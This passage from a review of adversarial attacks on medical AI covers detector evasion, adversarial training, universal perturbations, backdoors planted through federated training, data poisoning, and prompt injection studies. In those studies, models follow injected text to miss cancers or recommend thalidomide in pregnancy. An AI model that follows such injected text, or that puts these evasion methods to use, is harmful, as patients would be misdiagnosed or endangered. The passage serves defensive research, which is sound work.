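The idea is that an attack relies on a delicate pattern. Noise damages this pattern much more than it damages the picture, so adding noise shifts the model's prediction for an attacked image back towards the true diagnosis, while its prediction for a clean image barely changes.

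The detector caught 94.8% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones, across three network designs and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs). The paper's headline figure of 99.8% is the best single result. The paper cites the "inability to craft an adaptive attack" as one of the method's strengths.

The tests don't support that claim, because the paper reports no attempt at an adaptive attack. Its attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which left every attacked image just past the model's decision boundary, where noise can most easily restore the original diagnosis. The tests also excluded failed attacks, which is reasonable because those do no harm.

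An example with invented numbers shows what a more determined attacker could do. Suppose a model gives a diseased scan a score of +4, meaning a 98% probability of disease, and a score of 0 means 50%. Suppose also that noise removes 60% of an attack's effect.

| Invented example | Score after attack | Probability of disease | Score after noise | Probability after noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
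| Attack stops when the diagnosis changes | −0.2 | 45% | +2.3 | 91% | 46 points |
| Attack continues | −12 | about 0% | −2.4 | 8% | 8 points |

If clean images often move by up to 10 points, the second attack raises no alarm and the diagnosis is still wrong. This attack has to change the image more than a wrong diagnosis alone requires, but the limit on changes is probably high enough. The paper allowed changes of up to 0.01 of the brightness range, and Ma and colleagues found that 0.004 was nearly always enough to change a diagnosis. An attacker could also design the pattern to survive noise by averaging over many noisy copies, the method that Athalye and colleagues used against randomised defences in 2018.

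*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence based on almost the opposite observation. Test-Time Counter-Attack looks for images whose features move unusually little when the software adds noise, because attacks taken as far as possible tend to produce such images. An attacked image's features may therefore move too much under noise if the attack stopped early, and too little if it went very far. An attacker who knew about both checks would try to stop somewhere in between.

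Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska point out that adaptive attacks can defeat the Mahalanobis detector, which they use for comparison. Their own detector has not been tested against such attacks, so for now it is best seen as a lightweight filter against attackers who do not adapt to it. Even in that role, if one scan in 10,000 were an attack, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 300 false alarms for every real attack.

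### What adversarial training costs in diagnosis

Adversarial training has a better record against adaptive attacks, but it makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) investigated what a model loses when it is trained this way.

In one experiment, researchers slightly altered correctly classified training images so that a network mistook each one for a randomly chosen class, then labelled each image as that class. A specialist would see normal images with the wrong labels. Only the faint pattern that had fooled the network connected each image to its label.

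A new network trained on these images could still classify real ones. It identified 59% of tissue samples correctly, when guessing would give 11%, and told pneumonia from healthy lungs 82% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The faint patterns therefore contain real diagnostic information that people can't see. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore them because an attacker can change them easily.

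The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained models on the two datasets with the largest losses. "Corrupted" images have blur, noise, compression or similar damage not designed to fool the model.

| Balanced accuracy | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: corrupted | Hardened: clean | Hardened: corrupted | Hardened: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 88.6% | 24.9% | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
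| Retinal OCT scans | 82.9% | 27.7% | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

The ordinary models scored about zero under attack. But on 1,000 clean tissue images, spread evenly across the classes, the hardened model would make about 125 more mistakes than an ordinary one.

Whether that is worth it depends on how common attacks are. If a share r of images is attacked, the hardened model gets more images right when

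r > (accuracy lost on clean images) ÷ (accuracy lost on clean images + accuracy kept under attack)

This is 12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 57.5), or about 18%, for the tissue images and about 15% for the retinal scans. Hospitals are unlikely to face attacks on that scale. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and an attacker would choose the cases where a mistake is most profitable or harmful. A model that decides insurance claims may be worth hardening even if one that helps a radiologist sort ordinary scans isn't.

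Ordinary image damage may be a stronger reason to harden a model. By the same calculation, the hardened model performs better overall once about 37% of tissue images or 24% of retinal scans are corrupted. But training on damaged images might give much of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks, and Mouton and colleagues didn't try that. They also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the figures for full-sized scans could be quite different.

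Joel and colleagues compared adversarial training with a detector, using an even mix of clean and attacked images. On lung CT, both methods raised accuracy from about 51% to 76%. The detector did better on mammograms (76% against 67%), and adversarial training did better on brain MRI (88% against 74%). Combining them helped slightly on CT, but on mammograms and MRI the results fell between those of the two methods alone. The comparison makes the detector look better than it is, because the attacked images it rejected didn't count as errors, although someone would still have to read them. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

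### Smaller networks, transformers and ensembles

Ma and colleagues suspected that medical models are fragile partly because developers use networks designed for millions of varied photographs on much simpler tasks. They inferred this from how sharply the error rose when each image was changed slightly, but all their classifiers used the same design. David Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 by comparing medical models of different sizes but similar accuracy. The smaller models resisted attacks better, though adversarial training improved models of every size.

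The choice of architecture seemed to matter even more. Also in 2022, Narmin Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which analyse small neighbouring areas of an image, with transformers, which compare patches from across the whole image. On clean tissue slides the two were about equally accurate, but the transformers were far more robust, even without adversarial training. This protection seemed to have no drawback, and transformers have since become the standard design for large pathology models.

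For ECGs, Christopher Wiedeman and Ge Wang proposed using several networks that rely on different features. A penalty during training reduces the overlap between those features, and each network can also use a different range of frequencies in the signal. This method takes much less computation than adversarial training, and in their tests it mostly preserved accuracy on clean recordings while improving resistance to attack.

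Suppose three networks decide by majority vote, and an attack designed on one of them always fools that one. The attack then needs to fool only one of the other two. If it has a 90% chance of fooling each, it succeeds 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time. If the networks have so little in common that the chance is only 20%, it succeeds 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. These figures assume that the other two networks fail independently and that the attacker worked on only one network. An attacker who has all three can search for a change that fools two at once, so an ensemble's durability depends on how hard that search is.

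### One pattern for many models

The apparent advantage of transformers didn't last. In October 2025, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) reported attacks on seven transformer-based foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that developers adapt for many different products.

The team used one of the models to design a single faint pattern, then added it to every image. This cut that model's accuracy at identifying tissue types from about 97% to 12%. The pattern also worked on models that weren't used to design it, reducing Virchow2's accuracy from 97% to 26% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96% to 49%. On images from a different collection, accuracy dropped by about 20%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the damage came from the pattern's structure.

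This is a different kind of attack from those the 2022 study used, and the pattern is much stronger than the one-grey-level changes described above, so both results can be right. But they show that it is risky to rely on an architecture because it resisted the attacks in use at the time.

The pattern scrambles a model's features without steering it towards a chosen diagnosis, so it is better suited to sabotage than to fraud. Because the pattern is the same in every image, a laboratory that averaged many suspicious images might be able to recover it and then look for it. However, Wang and colleagues needed only about 13 minutes on one desktop graphics card to make a pattern, so an attacker could change it often. They suggest using such patterns in adversarial training, but didn't test this.

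Vision-language models face similar attacks. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered medical images only outside the area that matters for diagnosis. They designed the changes using public models, then tested them on others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer versions. In one example, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as normal.

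The team also tested two kinds of input cleaning, random noise and a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the image. Cleaning reduced the attack's score from 0.75 to about 0.51 on one open model and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on a medical one. These scores are a language model's ratings of how misleading each answer was, not success rates. They suggest that cleaning removes a third to a half of the effect of an attack that wasn't designed to survive it, though an adaptive attack would probably lose less.

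The changes were more visible than the paper suggests. Medical interns rated the quality of the altered images 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant noticeable changes and 5 meant no visible difference. Another defence would be to crop each image to the important area, but doctors and models often need the surroundings to make a diagnosis.

Suppliers can also limit what an attacker learns from each query. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* describes an attack that needs only the scores a model gives to possible next words. Withholding these scores would block this version of the attack, but not attacks that transfer from public models.

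Randomised smoothing would give these models a certified defence only if they stay accurate under the added noise, as Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) note in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. To cover a change of one grey level in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image (a distance of about 1.52), the noise needs a standard deviation of about half the range from black to white, even if 99.9% of the noisy copies get the same diagnosis. That much noise would hide most signs of early disease.

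### Hospitals that train a model together

In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patients' images. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. This protects privacy, but it doesn't make the finished model harder to fool.

Fime and colleagues tested models trained this way by five simulated hospitals. They built the models on CLIP, a public network that links images with text, and tried two defences that work without retraining. Test-Time Counter-Attack adds its own changes to suspicious images to undo the attack. CLIPure adjusts an image's features to make them more like those of a clean image.

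The paper concludes that both defences help, and the university's own account, *Secure Yet Fragile* (Nussbaum, 2026), also reports that they improved resilience. The detailed results are less encouraging. With the most common training method and no defence, the model identified organs on clean CT images 90% of the time, and a weak attack cut this to 77%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 74% with CLIPure and only 21% with Test-Time Counter-Attack. The attack success rate was about 14% in all three cases, so Test-Time Counter-Attack seems to have damaged normal classification without stopping the attack.

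On kidney tissue, the same defence appeared to raise accuracy from 4% to 32%, but accuracy was exactly 32.07% for every attack at every strength. This suggests that the model gave the same answer for every image, and that this answer was correct for about 32% of them.

One training method did much better when the hospitals retrained all of CLIP instead of only its final layer. Its accuracy rose from 3% to 96% under a weak attack and from 0% to 89% under a strong one, though full training took about four times as long. Ordinary training rarely makes a network this robust, so the attack may have failed to find a useful gradient, as happened with defensive distillation. Another training method scored only 5% after full retraining. An adaptive test would show whether the good result is real.

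The team also simulated a hospital that plants a hidden trigger in the shared model during training. In one case, the trigger worked half the time, but the model was still 76% accurate on normal tissue images, about the same as without the trigger. A hospital that tested the model only on clean images wouldn't notice anything wrong. Checking the images it later feeds to the model wouldn't prevent the attack either, because the attack happens during training.

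### Signing the image

Nearly all the attacks in this section need someone to change pixels after a machine has recorded them. A hospital can detect such changes without knowing anything about the attack:

1. The scanner calculates a short digital fingerprint of the image and its details, such as the patient's identity and the date. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different fingerprint.
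2. The scanner signs the fingerprint with a secret key stored inside it.
3. Just before analysis, the diagnostic software recalculates the fingerprint and uses the scanner's public key to check the signature. If they don't match, the software refuses the image and alerts someone.

Signing should last much longer than any of the detectors above, because knowing exactly how it works doesn't help an attacker who lacks the secret key. It also makes no difference how faint the attacker's change is or which model it targets.

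Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues showed in 2019 why hospitals need scanners that sign their images. With permission, they connected a small device to a hospital's network and intercepted CT scans on their way from the scanner. In a separate test, they used a neural network to add or remove lung tumours. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and missed it in 94% of those with tumours removed. Warning them about the tampering helped, but they still made many mistakes. A radiologist is not always a safe fallback, because an attacker who can change the scan can fool people as well as software. A signature would have exposed these changes.

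Hospitals routinely resize, compress and anonymise images, and each of these breaks the signature, so the software should check the original file and then do its own resizing. The signature also has to cover the patient's details, or an attacker could swap in a genuine scan from someone else. If the software accepts unsigned images from old scanners, an attacker can bypass the check by removing the signature.

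| Where the change happens | Who could make it | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the patient, such as marks on the skin or moved electrodes | The patient, or whoever prepares them | No |
| Inside the scanner or camera, before signing | Someone who controls the device | No |
| On the network or in the archive | An intruder or a member of staff | Yes |
| In the analysis computer, after the check | Someone who controls that computer | No |
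| In the model's training | A partner hospital or supplier | No |

Signing therefore pushes attackers towards harder methods. Breaking into a scanner takes more skill than changing a file in a poorly protected archive. Marks on skin, like stickers on a road sign, have to keep working as the angle and lighting change, and a pattern that differs by only one grey level wouldn't. Someone could still use a cruder method, such as hiding part of a mole with make-up.

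Photographs taken at home are the hardest to defend, because the patient controls both the phone and what it photographs. A phone could digitally sign its pictures, but the signature would also be valid for a photograph of someone else's skin or of an altered image on a screen. When a lot depends on the result, the clinic can retake the photograph with its own camera.

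## What protects clinical assistants that read text and video?

Clinical assistants built on language models routinely depend on sentences in patients' notes, which leaves them open to prompt injection. A digital signature can't show that those sentences are true, though it can show that nobody has changed a scan since the machine recorded it.

### Why the model can't just ignore the attacker's text

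A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a hospital, the sequence might contain the supplier's instructions, a doctor's question, the patient's notes and a guideline that the system has looked up. The model calculates

P(next token | instructions, question, notes, guideline)

then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Everything to the right of the bar can affect the result. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to the supplier's instructions, but that priority is only a learned tendency, and text unlike the training examples may override it. Databases had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a patient's name as a command. Language models have no such separation.

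*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as input that the model interprets "as instructions rather than data". This covers only part of the problem in medicine, because a note saying that specialists recommend a certain drug contains no instruction but can change the answer as much as a command would. The model should usually take such notes into account, since they are common in real records. Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would therefore not stop an attacker from inserting false information.

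| Route | How an attacker's text could get in |
|---|---|
| User's message | A malicious browser extension changes it on the way to the model |
| Patient's record | Someone edits a note, or a clinician copies in text from another system |
| Medical image | An outside clinic supplies an image with writing on it |
| Surgical video | Someone intercepts the feed from the camera and adds a caption |
| Retrieved document | The system looks up a guideline that someone has altered |

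### Attacks on scans, conversations and operations

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four models 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, photographs of melanomas and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the text sent with the image, in the image itself or in an earlier image.

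| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Text too faint for most people to notice worked about as well as clearly visible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It was much less effective on the two Claude models.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot, and attacked half of them. They used 12 scenarios and three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In the attacked conversations, software secretly added text to the patient's request for treatment. The chatbot made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of these 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 without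 an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe recommendation persisted after the patient asked about safety.

The scenarios ranged from red ginseng for high blood pressure to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. In all three runs, Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide, while the other two models recommended it every time. The attacker in this study controls the patient's own messages, and so has more access than someone who plants a document.

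AI surgical assistants could warn a team about bleeding or a sponge left inside the patient. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short clips covering eight such tasks. One attack added a false sentence to the question. Others added a caption to the video that looked like a reading from another monitoring system.

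| Model (accuracy) | No attack | False sentence in the question | Caption in first frame only | Caption throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

A surgeon who typed the same false sentence by mistake would probably expect the model to take it into account. Because the model can't identify who wrote the sentence, it has to weigh the text against the picture, and its output follows the text too often.

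The team also disguised the caption as routine equipment information. For GPT-o4-mini-high, this worked as well as the obvious version, cutting accuracy on clips with visible bleeding from 80% to 50%. It lowered the two Gemini models' accuracy by only 7 to 10 points. The test used only ten clips, so small differences between models mean little.

All these tests are simpler than clinical work. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used scenarios plausible in routine care. They rated the oncology study lower because it used deliberately deceptive inputs, which seems unfair since the study was about attackers. But a 30-second clip is very different from a three-hour operation, and a longer input might either weaken the effect of the attacker's text or make the text harder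 to notice.

### Do newer models resist better?

Most of these models are now old. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from February 2024, and even the surgical study, run in February 2026, used no model version later than June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the false sentence better than its predecessor, losing 0.35 of its accuracy instead of 0.48.

But better models haven't consistently been harder to mislead. In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tested the thalidomide scenario on three of the leading models at the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. Five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, which would still be far too high for this drug.

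The best evidence on later models comes from Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*. They took nearly 11,000 medical questions, added to each one false sentence supporting a wrong answer, and counted how many of a model's correct answers became wrong. The table gives results for the newest models, at the higher of the two reasoning settings tested for each.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Correct answers lost to one false sentence | Lost when it cites an authority | Lost when it comes from the patient |
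|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 36% | 47% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 40% | 50% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 65% | 94% | 14% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model without an attack, but under attack it lost the largest share of its correct answers among these three. It did worse than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model that lost 38% on its lowest reasoning setting. All three models rightly gave little weight to patients' theories about their own illness, but they gave far too much to anything that looked like a guideline or a discharge note, both of which an attacker can imitate.

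These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that the original answer was still correct in 84% of cases, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. The models also did much better, losing only 4% to 8% of their correct answers, when the text included a true sentence supporting the right answer and a false one supporting each wrong answer. That test is easier than a real attack, though, because an attacker would support one wrong answer, not several that contradict each other.

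In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues added a made-up detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, to descriptions of patients. GPT-4o accepted and elaborated on the detail 53% of the time. According to Respan, a software company, a 2026 follow-up found that GPT-5 did so 65% of the time. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests AI agents on clinical tasks, also found that a later model did the work better but was easier to manipulate.

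GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all now have successors, which seem to have no published results on the same questions. The successors may well do better, but resistance to adversarial inputs has both risen and fallen between versions, so a hospital can't assume that an upgrade will preserve it.

### Warnings and longer reasoning

The simplest defence is to warn the model that some of the text may be false. Omar and colleagues found that a warning reduced how often models accepted the made-up detail from 66% to 44% on average, and from 53% to 23% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues tried a warning on three models, and it reduced the share of correct answers lost by 10 to 14 percentage points. Even with the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro still lost about half of its correct answers.

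Clusmann and colleagues instead told four models to answer ethically. This cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but didn't help the other three. Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content in the image didn't help those three either.

A warning to treat text with suspicion doesn't identify which sentence is false. A model that can't recognise the false sentence can either ignore the warning or treat everything as suspect, including good advice. None of these studies tested attackers who knew about the warning, and such attackers could try to write text that looks like an exception to it.

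Asking models to reason step by step has had mixed results. In the surgical study, the models had to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was any bleeding. When the video had a false caption, this prompt raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 57% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 77%, and GPT-o4-mini-high fell from 50% to 37%. Every clip in this test showed bleeding, so a prompt that only made a model more likely to report bleeding would look like a defence.

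Zhang and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when a model's steps contradict its conclusion, for example when it describes flowing red fluid and then reports no bleeding. This could catch some attacks. But the caption also corrupted the steps, especially the descriptions of flow and amount, so a model could describe the scene wrongly and then reach a wrong conclusion that matches its description.

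Longer reasoning also had mixed effects on text, where a model that reasons carefully from a false rule will still reach a false conclusion. The extra reasoning slightly reduced the share of answers that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost, but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share from 38% to 54%.

Searching for outside evidence worked better. When Zhou and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources, its losses on one set of very hard questions fell from 82% to 16%. But each figure is based on only about 30 questions, and because the test is public, its answers may be online. An attacker could also plant false pages for the search to find.

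### Filters catch commands but miss persuasion

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared seven existing defences with one of their own. They tested systems in which several AI agents discuss a case and agree on an answer, a design meant to let the agents catch each other's mistakes. They used 591 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and added to each patient's record one passage supporting a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of their eight attacks, two used commands and six used persuasion.

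Discussion among the agents didn't reliably help, because they all read the same false passage. In one system built on Llama 3.3, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two thirds with one. Another system, MDAgents, assigns easy cases to one agent and harder ones to a team. The table shows how often its answers changed from the correct one to the one the attacker wanted.

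| Defence (system level) | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: accuracy, no attack | Llama: attack success | Llama: accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 89% | 61% | 81% |
| Warning | 19% | 91% | 61% | 79% |
| Markers around the record | 28% | 91% | 62% | 80% |
| Model trained to ignore instructions in data | not tested | not tested | 55% | 62% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detects injected text) | 19% | 89% | 36% | 81% |
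| PromptArmor (finds and removes injected text) | 15% | 91% | 24% | 80% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 4% | 89% | 7% | 81% |

Markers around the record, meant to separate instructions from data, made no useful difference. Training a model to ignore instructions in data helped slightly but made the model much less accurate. Neither method protects against an adversarial sentence that contains no instruction.

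PromptGuard 2 has the same weakness. It blocked every attack that gave a command, but didn't reduce the success of any of the six attacks that used persuasion. When it raises an alarm, the system gives no answer, so an attacker who only wants to disable the assistant could do so by adding an obvious command to the record.

How well a filter works also depends on where the harmful text enters. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested attacks placed either in the user's message or in a retrieved document. A filter on the user's message cut Llama 3.1 70B's rate of severely harmful answers from 87% to 69% when the attack was in that message, but had almost no effect when it was in a document (38% against 36%). Filtering the documents helped some models but not others. The percentages are probably too high, because about 27% of the AI judge's verdicts were unreadable and the study counted those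 answers as unsafe.

Video may be easier to filter than text. A self-driving car has to read road signs, but a model looking for bleeding doesn't need the writing on the screen. Software could cover all on-screen text before the model receives the video, although a caption placed over the tissue would be harder to remove without hiding something important. An encrypted, authenticated connection from the camera would make captions harder to add. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking frames for embedded text and securing the connection, but didn't test either.

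### Checking each judgment against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues based their own defence on the finding that a model will usually reject a false passage when asked about it separately, even after following it as part of the record. When they asked whether the patient's findings supported the passage, the model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time.

The defence, published in October 2026, makes this separate check routine. It relies on the distinction doctors already make in their notes between findings and judgments. Findings are what someone reported, measured or saw, such as a fever or a test result, and judgments are the conclusions drawn from them, such as a diagnosis or a recommendation.

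1. The assistant reads the whole record and answers as usual.
2. A small language model labels each sentence in the record as a finding or a judgment.
3. A larger model checks whether any judgment supports the assistant's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
4. Otherwise, the larger model tests every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the assistant's answer, and its instructions tell it to ignore who is supposed to have made each claim.
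5. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the assistant answers again.

If O is the set of findings, I is the set of judgments, S is the assistant and C is the check, the answer after any deletion is

S(O ∪ {i in I : C(i, O) = pass}, question)

The attacker's sentence is usually one of the judgments, so it can't serve as evidence for itself. When the team skipped the labelling and checked judgments against the whole record, an attack that cited a false expert consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 10% with labelling.

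In one example, a newborn had been exposed to HIV, and the assistant correctly recommended a preventive drug. When the record included a false consensus note, it recommended only reassurance and follow-up. The check rejected the note because the findings didn't support it, but kept a true statement that the mother's detectable viral load put the baby at high risk. The assistant then recommended the drug again.

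Across the systems tested on MedQA, the defence cut attack success to 4–7% and changed accuracy by less than one point when there was no attack. It was less effective on the retrieved documents from *MPIB*, where it reduced harmful answers from 27% to 14% for MDAgents with Qwen. Most failures occurred in the fourth step, where the larger model accepted about 13% of the false passages.

The defence also deletes good advice. Sakib and colleagues added true notes that supported the correct answer, which raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% when the defence was running. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence reduced it to 52%. The defence keeps only what the model can confirm, so it is most likely to delete a specialist's advice when the model has the least information about the condition.

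This may be a bigger problem in a hospital than in an exam. The defence intervened in only about 1% of exam questions that contained no attack, but those questions consist mostly of findings. Real notes contain years of other doctors' conclusions, some based on examinations that nobody wrote down, and the defence might delete many of these conclusions.

### What attackers who adapted achieved

The team ran two kinds of tougher test on 100 of the questions. In the first, the attacker knew how the defence worked and targeted one of its steps. In the second, the attacker didn't know about the defence but could rewrite the text up to five times after seeing the assistant's answer.

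| Attack on MDAgents with Qwen | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Disguises its recommendation as a finding | 19% | 3% |
| Argues against the other answers without naming its own | 52% | 13% |
| Says that its recommendation has passed a check | 38% | 7% |
| Rewrites a command after each answer | 77% | 31% |
| Rewrites an argument after each answer | 64% | 27% |

Each attack has a different success rate without the defence, so the fairest comparison is the share of successes that the defence prevents. Against the original eight attacks, it prevented (26.8 − 3.7) ÷ 26.8 = 86%. Against rewritten text, it prevented 58% to 60%. That gives

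durability ≈ 0.58 ÷ 0.86 to 0.60 ÷ 0.86 = 67% to 70%

This is a good result for a defence that needs no training. But the rewriting attacker may have gained more from extra attempts than from anything it learned between them. Six independent attempts with a 6% chance each would succeed at least once in 31% of cases (1 − 0.94⁶), which is the rate the team measured. If repeated attempts explain most of the success, hospitals can reduce the risk by limiting how often anyone can resubmit a case. An outsider who plants a note in a record usually can't see the assistant's answer, so they can't use it to improve the note.

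Nobody has yet tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works and can rewrite the text. Because the checking model is public, such an attacker could run their own copy and keep rewriting a false judgment until it passed. The hospital would see only the final version, so limiting the number of attempts wouldn't help. A private checking model would make this harder, but text written to pass a public model might also pass the private one.

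### Limiting what the assistant can order

Hospitals can also limit the harm a misled assistant does. For example, ordering software could refuse thalidomide for any patient whose record shows a pregnancy, whatever the assistant recommends. An attacker's text can't change a fixed rule, and knowing the rule doesn't help the attacker get around it. None of the studies above tested this kind of limit, but it should keep working however much attacks on language models improve.

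However, it covers only the mistakes that someone has written a rule for. It also does little when the harm comes from doing nothing, as with a missed cancer or unnoticed bleeding. A patient advised by a chatbot at home may also buy red ginseng without anyone placing an order.

Requiring a doctor to approve every recommendation may offer little protection, since the hostile assistant in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* cut physicians' share of correct decisions from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected, and only two of the 225 physicians suspected systematic manipulation. Approval would probably work better if doctors had to record their own decision before reading the assistant's recommendation, though that would take away much of the time the assistant saves.

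### What if the findings are false?

The findings-based defence and a rule that checks whether a patient is pregnant both depend on the findings being true. An attacker who can no longer add a false recommendation might therefore add a false test result. Sakib and colleagues say that false findings are outside the defence's scope and that someone has to check them at their source. Their test with a recommendation disguised as a finding doesn't show whether the defence would stop a false finding, because the disguised passage still recommended something, and a false blood test result needn't mention any treatment.

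In that case the defence could help the attacker. Suppose someone changes a kidney test result to look normal. A pharmacist's earlier advice to reduce a drug's dose would then seem unfounded, and the check might delete it. Without the defence, the advice would have stayed in the record and might have alerted the assistant or a doctor to the contradiction.

No defence that reads only the patient's record can fully protect a clinical assistant. If an attacker changes one patient's record to match what another patient's true record could contain, the software has the same information in both cases and can't distinguish the false record from the true one. Detecting the change requires information from outside the record.

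Laboratory results can often be checked against another source. Software could take each value directly from the laboratory's system and flag any note that disagrees with it, and a doctor could repeat an important test before starting a dangerous treatment. Symptoms are much harder to verify, because the patient may be the only source. Patients who want a particular drug can already lie to a doctor, but a chatbot lets them try many versions of their story quickly.

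False findings probably take more work to write than false recommendations. The attacker has to choose a result that leads to the desired decision and doesn't conflict with the rest of the record. This requires medical knowledge and some access to the patient's notes, while an attacker can write a false consensus note without either. The defence is still useful if many attackers can't or won't do the extra work, as with other attacks that move to a channel that is harder to use. But a language model can now supply much of the medical knowledge, so access to the record may be the main obstacle.

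Nobody seems to have measured how often false findings would get past this defence. The closest evidence is the experiment by Omar and colleagues, in which models accepted made-up details in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. A false but plausible result for a real medical test should be even harder to recognise than a test that doesn't exist.

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data. Alber and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into a language model's training data, and NYU Langone, the team's institution, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase in harmful answers as 4.8% and notes that scores on standard tests didn't change, so ordinary testing would have missed it. The team's defence compared answers with a database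 of medical facts. It caught 92% of the harmful answers, and 81% of those it flagged were harmful. But attackers could also target the database, or any trusted source that a hospital adds to help the findings-based check. The findings-based check also relies on its model's own medical knowledge, so poisoned training data could lead it to approve a false judgment. Using different developers' models for the assistant and the check wouldn't help if both models had been trained on the same false pages.

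## How much does protection depend on the particular sensor and hardware?

Two cars running the same object detector, or two hospitals running the same diagnostic software, can differ in how easy they are to fool because their hardware differs. The laser attack that removed most of the points from some LiDARs and almost none from another was an extreme case. A sensor's materials and circuits determine which signals it picks up, and its internal processing determines how those signals become data. Hardware also affects what a model learns, because developers train it on data from particular devices.

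### Cameras with and without an infrared filter

Most camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Ordinary cameras have a filter that blocks it, because it distorts colours, but some carmakers leave the filter out to help the camera work better in the dark. Manufacturers seldom publish whether a car's cameras have the filter. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) say that, to the best of their knowledge, the Tesla Model 3's cameras lack it.

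Researchers attacked cameras without infrared filters by shining an infrared laser at a traffic sign. A driver sees a normal sign, but the camera records a purple or orange patch, and the software misreads the sign. Indoors, the attack succeeded in at least 90% of trials on each of four cameras. Outdoors, from a car moving at up to 13 km/h, the software misread the sign in at least 80% of frames. According to the project's website, *ilr attack*, the team had removed the infrared filter from one of the two automotive cameras. As sold, that camera would presumably have blocked most of the attack.

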